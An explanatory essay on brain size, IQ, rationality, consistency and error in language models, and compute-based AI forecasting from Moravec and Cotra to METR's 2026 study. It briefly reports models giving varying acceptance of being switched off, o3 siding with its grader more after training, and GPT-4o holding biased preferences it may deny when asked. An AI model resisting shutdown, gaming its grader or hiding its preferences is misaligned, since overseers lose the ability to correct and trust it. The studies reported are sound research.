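Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) estimated in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the brain of an adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average of 86 billion. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in humans, even though the elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much. The researchers suggest that elephants need the extra neurons in the cerebellum to control the trunk, which has no bones or joints and can move in a vast number of ways.

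If the total number of neurons determined intelligence, elephants would be far more intelligent than people. The comparison is good evidence against that idea, although it rests on a single animal. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues also take it as support for the hypothesis that people's abilities come from the number of neurons in the cortex. That hypothesis is harder to establish from a few species, because humans also rank highest on other measures, such as brain size relative to body size. Whales may be an exception to it. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number, though they used a different counting method. Researchers also lack a test of rational behaviour that is fair to people, elephants and whales.

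Larger brains also have disadvantages. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that in most mammals neurons grow as the brain grows, so they lie further apart and signals take longer to travel between them. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40%.

Most primate neurons stay small even in larger brains, so the number of neurons rises faster with brain size in primates than in rodents. When one species has twice the brain mass of another, it has roughly twice as many neurons if both are primates, but only 60% more if both are rodents. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist who reviewed the evidence across species, concluded that only the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their activity correlate closely with intelligence. If Roth is right, communication speed matters as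 well as the number of processing units, as it does in computers. A 2009 study of people is consistent with this, since those whose brain areas were connected by shorter paths tended to have higher IQs.

### What g measures, and whether it can go beyond the human range

The general factor g reflects the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the example of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in which maths and verbal scores have a correlation of 0.72. In the simplest model of g, a person's score on test i is

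scoreᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly the test reflects g, and eᵢ covers luck and any skills that only this test needs. If we put everything in standard units, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Three tests with λ values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would therefore have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Psychologists start from the correlations and work backwards. Here, λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which gives 0.8 for the first test. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* describes building a g factor from four tests and comparing it with brain volume.

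This calculation uses only the differences among the people who took the tests, so we can't tell from it whether the same pattern would hold for machines. The IQ scale is also limited by the number of people. A score of 190 is six standard deviations above average, which about one person in a billion should reach. About one person in 76 billion should reach 200, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive.

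The blogger Sarah Constantin still thought it reasonable to suppose that g measures something of wider significance, which a machine might have much more of than any human, because g accounts for much of the variation in nearly every intelligence test and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Aaronson put her argument to Pinker, who accepts that g is a valid measure of differences between people.

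Pinker compared g to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with powerful engines also tend to have good suspension and sound systems, so a single rating is useful to buyers, but nobody could design a supercar by imagining a higher rating. Pinker added that by the 1970s simple programs could already beat people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, but that this did not help anyone build self-driving cars or cure cancer.

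Aaronson replied that superintelligence could mean being as far above John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was above an average person, and needn't mean faster calculation or more memory. He thought we would recognise such a being if we met one, and saw no reason in physics or logic why it couldn't exist.

Pinker is right that we can't extrapolate the score itself. In people, a good memory for digits tends to go with other abilities, but a machine can recall a million digits and do nothing else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that an excellent IQ test result doesn't show that an AI system has broad abilities, and that strange mistakes don't show that it lacks them.

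However, the comparison with cars also supports Aaronson's view. A new family car may well have a better engine, suspension and sound system than any family car from the 1960s, because engineers improved each of them. In the same way, machines could surpass people at every ability that contributes to g. That would be superhuman intelligence on most definitions, but it would come from many separate improvements and wouldn't show that g is a single quantity that rises with processing power.

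### Rational thinking in people

IQ tests don't directly measure how well people make decisions. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, later joined by Maggie Toplak, have tested rational thinking separately, using tasks where answers can be judged by logic, probability or decision theory.

In one kind of task, people guess the colour of a card drawn at random from seven red cards and three blue ones. They do this ten times, putting the card back after each draw. Many guess red seven times and blue three times, so they can expect to be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always guessing red would raise this to 70%. In another task, people can draw from a small tray in which one bean in ten wins a prize, or a large tray in which eight in a hundred do. Some choose the large tray because it contains more winning beans, although their chance of winning is lower.

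In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West found that students with higher SAT scores made both of these mistakes less often. But many other well-known biases were barely related to SAT scores. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue something because they have already paid for it.

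Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. For example, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to ban an equally dangerous American car from German roads. In a 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Toplak concluded that the strength of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

Yet when the three psychologists combined some twenty kinds of task into a single test, described in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*, the total score had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. This is less contradictory than it looks, because adding up many tasks averages out what is peculiar to each one. Suppose each of twenty tasks has a correlation of only 0.3 with IQ and 0.15 with each of the others. The total then has a correlation with IQ of

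20 × 0.3 / √(20 + 380 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68.

So intelligent people can be much more rational overall and still be no better at avoiding a particular bias. The overall score also depends on the test's mix of tasks, because probability puzzles favour people who are good at maths and myside bias tasks don't.

Stanovich's explanation is that people avoid a mistake only if they notice that their first answer may be wrong, know a better method, and have enough mental capacity to carry it out. Intelligence helps mostly with the last of these. A student who is asked only about the German car has no reason to suspect bias, so extra mental capacity goes unused.

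### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers can compare language models of different sizes, though they can't enlarge a person's brain to test the effect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more capable models have more consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

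An agent with consistent preferences doesn't prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Someone who chose between each pair of outcomes by tossing a coin would, on average, produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest AI models did so in less than 1% of groups.

The team then tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

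P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Utility functions of this kind predicted choices more accurately for more capable models.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models' answers matched their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time.

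But in one test, larger models seemed less rational. The team offered models $1,000 now or a different amount later, and found that hyperbolic discounting described their choices increasingly well as the models got larger. People discount the future in a similar way, and it can make them change their minds for no good reason. Suppose an agent values an amount A, due in t months, at A / (1 + 0.2t). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 next month, because 1,150 / 1.2 is only 958. If both payments are a year further off, it prefers the $1,150, because 1,150 / 3.6 = 319 and 1,000 / 3.4 = 294. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. Exponential discounting, which fitted the larger models less well, doesn't cause such reversals.

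Consistent preferences aren't necessarily good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences if asked directly. A larger model may be more consistent partly because it understands the questions better. Since the models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, the researchers suspect that these preferences come from similar training text.

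### Whether larger models make more random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of mistakes models make. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a systematic error, or bias, while one whose answers change from one attempt to the next has a random error, or variance. The team put each question to the same model at least 30 times and divided the error as

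error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence here means the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if it is all random.

This ratio is easy to misread. Suppose a model writes code for a test, and the result is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p.

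| | Passes the test | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Stronger model | 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The stronger model is better, and its answers vary no more than the weaker model's, but its errors count as four times as incoherent because it has lost most of its bias. A rise in error-incoherence therefore means that a larger share of the remaining error is random, not that the model has become less rational.

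Hägele and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They judged each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As size increased, the share of their errors that was random fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones. The rise was noisy, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models but not in Meta's Llama 3.

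The results for reasoning length were clearer. The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 on graduate-level science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In general, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

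In a simpler experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, which means their grasp of the goal improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

Averaging several of a model's answers reduces the randomness in the result. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so the average of four had about a quarter of the variance of a single answer, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging uses more computing power to make the same model more reliable. But an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

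Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The evidence is limited because they chose tasks with clear correct answers and little risk of rewarding the wrong thing. They acknowledge that training for a badly chosen goal produces an error that greater capability doesn't remove. The traffic controllers in section four had this problem.

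The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked a list of 60 entities (people, animals, organisations and AI models) by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. This may reflect how people think of intelligence more than it reflects the entities themselves. A clever person with complicated goals can seem confused to someone who doesn't know what those goals are.

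### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Models do better on many tests when they reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are, which is always two.

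Claude Opus 4 got almost all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. It often reached the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers. When the distractions were computer code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's rose with longer reasoning.

Familiar settings sometimes misled the models. The birthday paradox concerns how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. Gema and colleagues described such a room but asked only how many rooms there were. Models tended to recognise the paradox and start on the complicated calculation. One model, o3, did better when the question contained more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

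Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which were plausible factors but predicted little. Showing it eight or sixteen students with their actual grades largely corrected this. A model that lacks data can therefore reason its way from a good simple rule to a worse complicated one, much as an elaborate statistical model can do worse than a manager's rule of thumb.

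The results depended on how the researchers varied how long the models reasoned. In some tests they gave the model a larger or smaller reasoning budget, and in others they took five answers to the same question and compared the longer with the shorter ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but not with larger budgets. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so comparing answers by length doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes. The budget tests are better evidence of whether it did, and their results were more mixed. On logic puzzles, all the models did worse in their longer answers, but larger budgets had no consistent effect.

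The team also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 47% of answers, down from 60%, while o3's acceptance rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1's barely changed. So extra processing can move models in opposite directions, even on a question where developers would like them all to give the same answer.

These tasks show that longer reasoning can make models perform worse, but not how often it does. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. The effect also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that models answering questions about sound also got worse with longer reasoning, or showed no clear gain. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, longer reasoning helped, up to a point. When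 the training also penalised overthinking, accuracy reached 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning.

### How far the findings agree

Consistency, accuracy and freedom from bias are different parts of rational behaviour, and each of these studies measures only some of them. For example, a watch that is always ten minutes slow is consistent but never right, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow may be right on average but is unreliable.

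Mazeika's team found that larger models were more consistent, while Hägele's team found that larger models' errors were often more random. The difference in tasks helps to explain this. Mazeika's team asked for a single letter, while Hägele's mostly set problems that took long reasoning or many actions. Small chances of error add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without a mistake.

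The two teams would also describe the same behaviour differently. Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, which they give as an example of incoherence. Under Mazeika and colleagues' method, a model that chose each answer half the time would be indifferent between them, which is consistent with having a utility function.

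The evidence from people and models agrees better on accuracy. People with faster reactions and larger brains tend to do somewhat better on tests, and larger models usually do much better than smaller ones of the same family. In both cases, a particular bias can remain, as the students' views on dangerous cars and Opus 4's predictions of grades show. But the resemblance may be superficial, since people favour their own side for reasons that have nothing to do with how a language model weighs sleep against study.

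Most of this evidence doesn't isolate processing power. People with larger brains may also differ from others in health, genes and upbringing, and the more capable models have usually had more or better training as well as more parameters. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The two studies of reasoning length share several authors, so they aren't fully independent.

The cleanest comparison is between different reasoning budgets for the same model, because only the amount of processing changes. Larger budgets raised accuracy on the graduate-level science questions but lowered Opus 4's accuracy at counting fruit. On the fruit question, a better program would have stopped reasoning once it reached the correct answer, two.

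## Forecasting AI from computing power

Some forecasters predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers become as powerful as a brain. Their forecast requires not only that some program could turn extra computing power into intelligence, but also that somebody finds that program at about the time the hardware becomes affordable. Training has to give the system goals close to the ones its developers intended, and extra computation has to help with the tasks people care about. In the formula V(l, M, E), these forecasters extrapolate the power of the machine M and assume that the program, goal and environment won't prevent that power from producing intelligence.

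### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. Hans Moravec was a roboticist and knew how much computation those programs needed. The estimate goes as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
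2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
4. Machines with human abilities will make economic sense when that much computing power costs about $1,000.

Moravec's estimate falls within Carlsmith's later range for the brain. Moravec checked it against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of the estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

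In 1998 a $20 million supercomputer could perform roughly 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or 1.5 × 10⁸ per $1,000. Reaching 10¹⁴ per $1,000 would take a little over 19 doublings of computing power per dollar. That would happen in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s, or in 2017 if it doubled every year, as it did in the late 1990s. Moravec predicted that it would happen in the 2020s.

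Moravec expected programs to keep up with faster computers because they had done so before. Robots whose computers ran a million instructions a second could follow a white line, and those with a hundred million could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built rules when computers were slow, and learned new typefaces from examples once computers were ten times faster. These examples are reasonable evidence about vision, where researchers knew roughly what to compute but lacked the speed, and much weaker evidence about planning or scientific research.

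Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was good. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $1,600 in 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. But such a card could not have learned to do what a person does, because learning a skill takes far more computation than using it. Google trained its language model PaLM, also from 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, according to Epoch AI. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 800 years for that. Moravec had foreseen part of this problem, and suggested that computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful would do the learning "at the factory" and pass the results on to cheap robots. One such computer could train PaLM in under ten months. But the forecast did not estimate how much learning a human-level system would need.

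### Cotra's biological anchors

In a long 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 discussion of the report, adds that such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

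As Epoch AI explains, Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when somebody would be able to pay for it. The human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, but it isn't clear what counts as the brain's training.

One way to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI is to count everything a brain computes between birth and the age of 32, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's initial figure was about 10²⁷, which allows for machines learning a thousand times less efficiently than children. Cotra thought even this was too low and raised it to 10²⁸, because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The lower figure also implied that a system trained with as much computation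 as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, would have had a good chance of being transformative.

Another answer is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. The total is about 10⁴¹, ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

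Three estimates in between start with a neural network that does as much computation as the brain per "subjective second", the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. Cotra multiplied the computation per subjective second by the number of subjective seconds of training, which depends on how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has improved the model. About a second is enough if the task is to guess the next word, but it could take years if the task is to run a business. The last estimate assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

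| Comparison | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

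Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these figures are much too low. Each figure is the middle of a wide range.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

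### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec who expects strong AI in about 2010. Some readers objected that this was unfair to Moravec, who in his 1988 book expected a personal computer to match the brain in about forty years.

Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't depend on the date, is that evolution and gradient descent (the method that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training) are different procedures, so the computation one used is a poor guide to how much the other needs. He accepted that AI would arrive eventually, but thought people almost never correctly predict when an invention will arrive until it is about two years away. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would keep looking and probably find a faster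 one first.

One reply is that the forecast was meant as a rough upper limit. Training one enormous model with 2020 algorithms is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so Epoch AI suggests treating the date when somebody can afford it as a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky objects in his dialogue that 2050 is too late to be the best guess if researchers are likely to find a method that needs less computation, and that it isn't an upper limit if they know so little that training will take far more computation than biology did.

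On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky made a more modest defence, arguing that even without most of Cotra's assumptions, AI models will probably reach a size comparable to the human brain within a decade or so, and developers will probably be able to afford some of the most extreme amounts of computation this century. These conclusions are easier to defend because they concern only model size and computing power. They imply a date for human-level AI only if the right program also exists.

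### When training runs passed the lifetime figure

Training PaLM in 2022 took more than 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for a human lifetime's computation before the thousandfold allowance is added. PaLM could explain jokes and write short programs, but it couldn't carry out a project on its own. By 2026 the largest training runs had probably reached 10²⁷ operations, the estimate with the allowance, although outsiders have to estimate the size of these runs from each company's supply of chips.

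The newer systems could do far more. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, could do a growing share of those that take hours, and was close to doing those that take a day. Later that year AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. But AI companies still employed human researchers, and the world hadn't yet changed as it did in the Industrial Revolution. So reaching the lifetime figure was not enough to produce a transformative model by Cotra's definition. This is weak evidence against the whole forecast, because Cotra had given the lifetime comparison a weight of only 5%.

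Even so, the later dates looked too late, and in 2022 Cotra moved the median earlier, to 2040. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to the model's rate of algorithmic improvement, which has nothing to do with biology.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training computation × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in a chosen starting year, divided by the computation needed to reach it now. If a developer can match a 2020 model with a tenth of the computation, the gain since 2020 is ten.

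Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the best program of 2019 matched one from 2012 using 1/44 of the training computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because it is easier to improve a program for one narrow test than for many different abilities. Cotra admitted in the report that this part of the model had received the least research. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the estimate rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

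In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports the result. Training computation had grown 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms had become 3 times as efficient each year, where Cotra had expected about 1.3. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6. (The yearly factors are rounded.)

At 3.6-fold growth a year, training computation increases by a factor of 3.6⁶, or about 2,200, over the six years from 2020 to 2026. Algorithmic gains of 3-fold a year multiply this by 3⁶ = 729, so effective compute grows about 1.6 million-fold. At Cotra's rate, algorithms would have contributed a factor of less than five.

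Faster growth in effective compute brings the forecast dates much closer. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from there, it reaches the lifetime figure of 10²⁸ in 2029 and 3 × 10³⁴, the figure with the most weight, in 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it reaches them in about 2025 and 2031. These dates are rough because they assume steady growth, whereas Cotra expected spending to slow. But Crox got a similar result from a fuller model, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's forecast. Davidson allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch's growth rates, the model gives 2030.

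Fast growth also makes the choice of biological comparison less important. A thousandfold error in the computation required moves the forecast date by more than five years at Cotra's growth rate, but by less than three at the faster rate. This may be why, as Astral Codex Ten notes, using only the most plausible comparison would barely have changed the forecast. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late, but a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have corrected most of the error without assuming a new method of building AI.

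Effective compute is a better basis for inferring intelligence than computing power alone because it also accounts for the learning program. It multiplies the computation used in training by the algorithmic gain, which is how many times more computation the old program would have needed to match the new one. A better program therefore raises effective compute even if nobody buys more chips, but other people's discoveries don't raise it for a machine whose program never improves.

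The conversion depends on the task, however. Trying every order takes about 35 times as many steps as the delivery robot's better program when there are ten parcels, and about 180,000 times as many when there are fifteen. Astral Codex Ten reports that in machine learning, too, measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of about ten between easy and hard tasks, which is why a study of image classifiers was a poor guide to the progress of leading language models.

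Effective compute also leaves out the goal and the environment. For example, more training made o3 side with its grader more often, and no amount of effective compute would shorten a three-year drug trial.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that scores on its capability index began to rise faster in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the gain therefore comes from computation done when people use the model, which Cotra's forecast didn't count.

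Another measure, a model's time horizon, sped up more gradually. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, falling to 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and 6.5-fold if it doubles every 135. Yet several training runs much larger than GPT-4's produced no very large jumps. Greenblatt had also seen fairly good arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the horizon didn't reach eight hours by then.

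People disagree about whether reasoning models were the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had predicted. Astral Codex Ten argues that they were too small a change to count when forecasters deal in factors of a trillion. A critic replied that reasoning models explain a large part of the recent speed-up. By outside estimates, GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier steps in the series had each increased it about a hundredfold. Others answered that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

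For forecasting, when a new method starts to work matters more than how it is classified. Someone who knew in 2022 exactly how many chips developers would buy could have predicted the size of their training runs, but not that a different way of using the chips would start to produce good results in 2024.

### Forecasting from AI's effect on AI research

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now gives little weight to comparisons with brains. Its model starts from a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute such an AI requires and when companies will have that much.

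The requirement was originally set using METR's time horizons. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up engineers, estimating how long the extra speed takes to double, and extending that trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work nine times as fast after two years.

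The group had already been revising its dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

A much larger change came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the faster pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

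In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

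They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
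| Keep only runs of the group's own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data about the same company. The last method's dates also depend on which runs the forecasters keep, and they moved later when the forecasters kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

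METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule out a single jump. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling comes on top of most of the acceleration that followed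 the arrival of reasoning models.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, used effective compute to work out what doubling the pace of progress implies. By Epoch's figures, effective compute normally grows about 10.8-fold a year, so doubling the pace means about 117-fold growth in one year. If training computation still grows only 3.6-fold, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 32, instead of the usual 3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as usual. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses similar assumptions and estimates 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.

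Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows no faster, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. The match is encouraging, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

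Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, since otherwise their ideas wait to be tested. Tadepalli uses a model in which

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

In this model, tripling the computing power for experiments speeds up progress by about 64% even if the researchers work no faster. Counting the growth in research computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. That would weaken the case for the AI Futures Project's dates, because AI would contribute less to its own improvement than the project assumes.

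Computing power may play a larger role in intelligence than training runs alone suggest, because developers also use computers to search for better programs. A larger machine can therefore improve both factors in effective compute, the amount of computation and the efficiency of the programs. How much this helps depends on how far the extra experiments make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

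### Trends and particular abilities

Computing power is a good basis for forecasting the general trend in AI progress while developers keep using the same family of methods. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, and effective compute has so far tracked the general improvement in language models. The trend doesn't determine when a model will acquire a particular ability. Two forecasters can agree on next year's effective compute but disagree about whether a model will be able to run a research project, because they have different views of what the project requires.

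Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than its authors later measured. But AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year, sooner than most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had expected.

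## Comparing the capabilities of different systems

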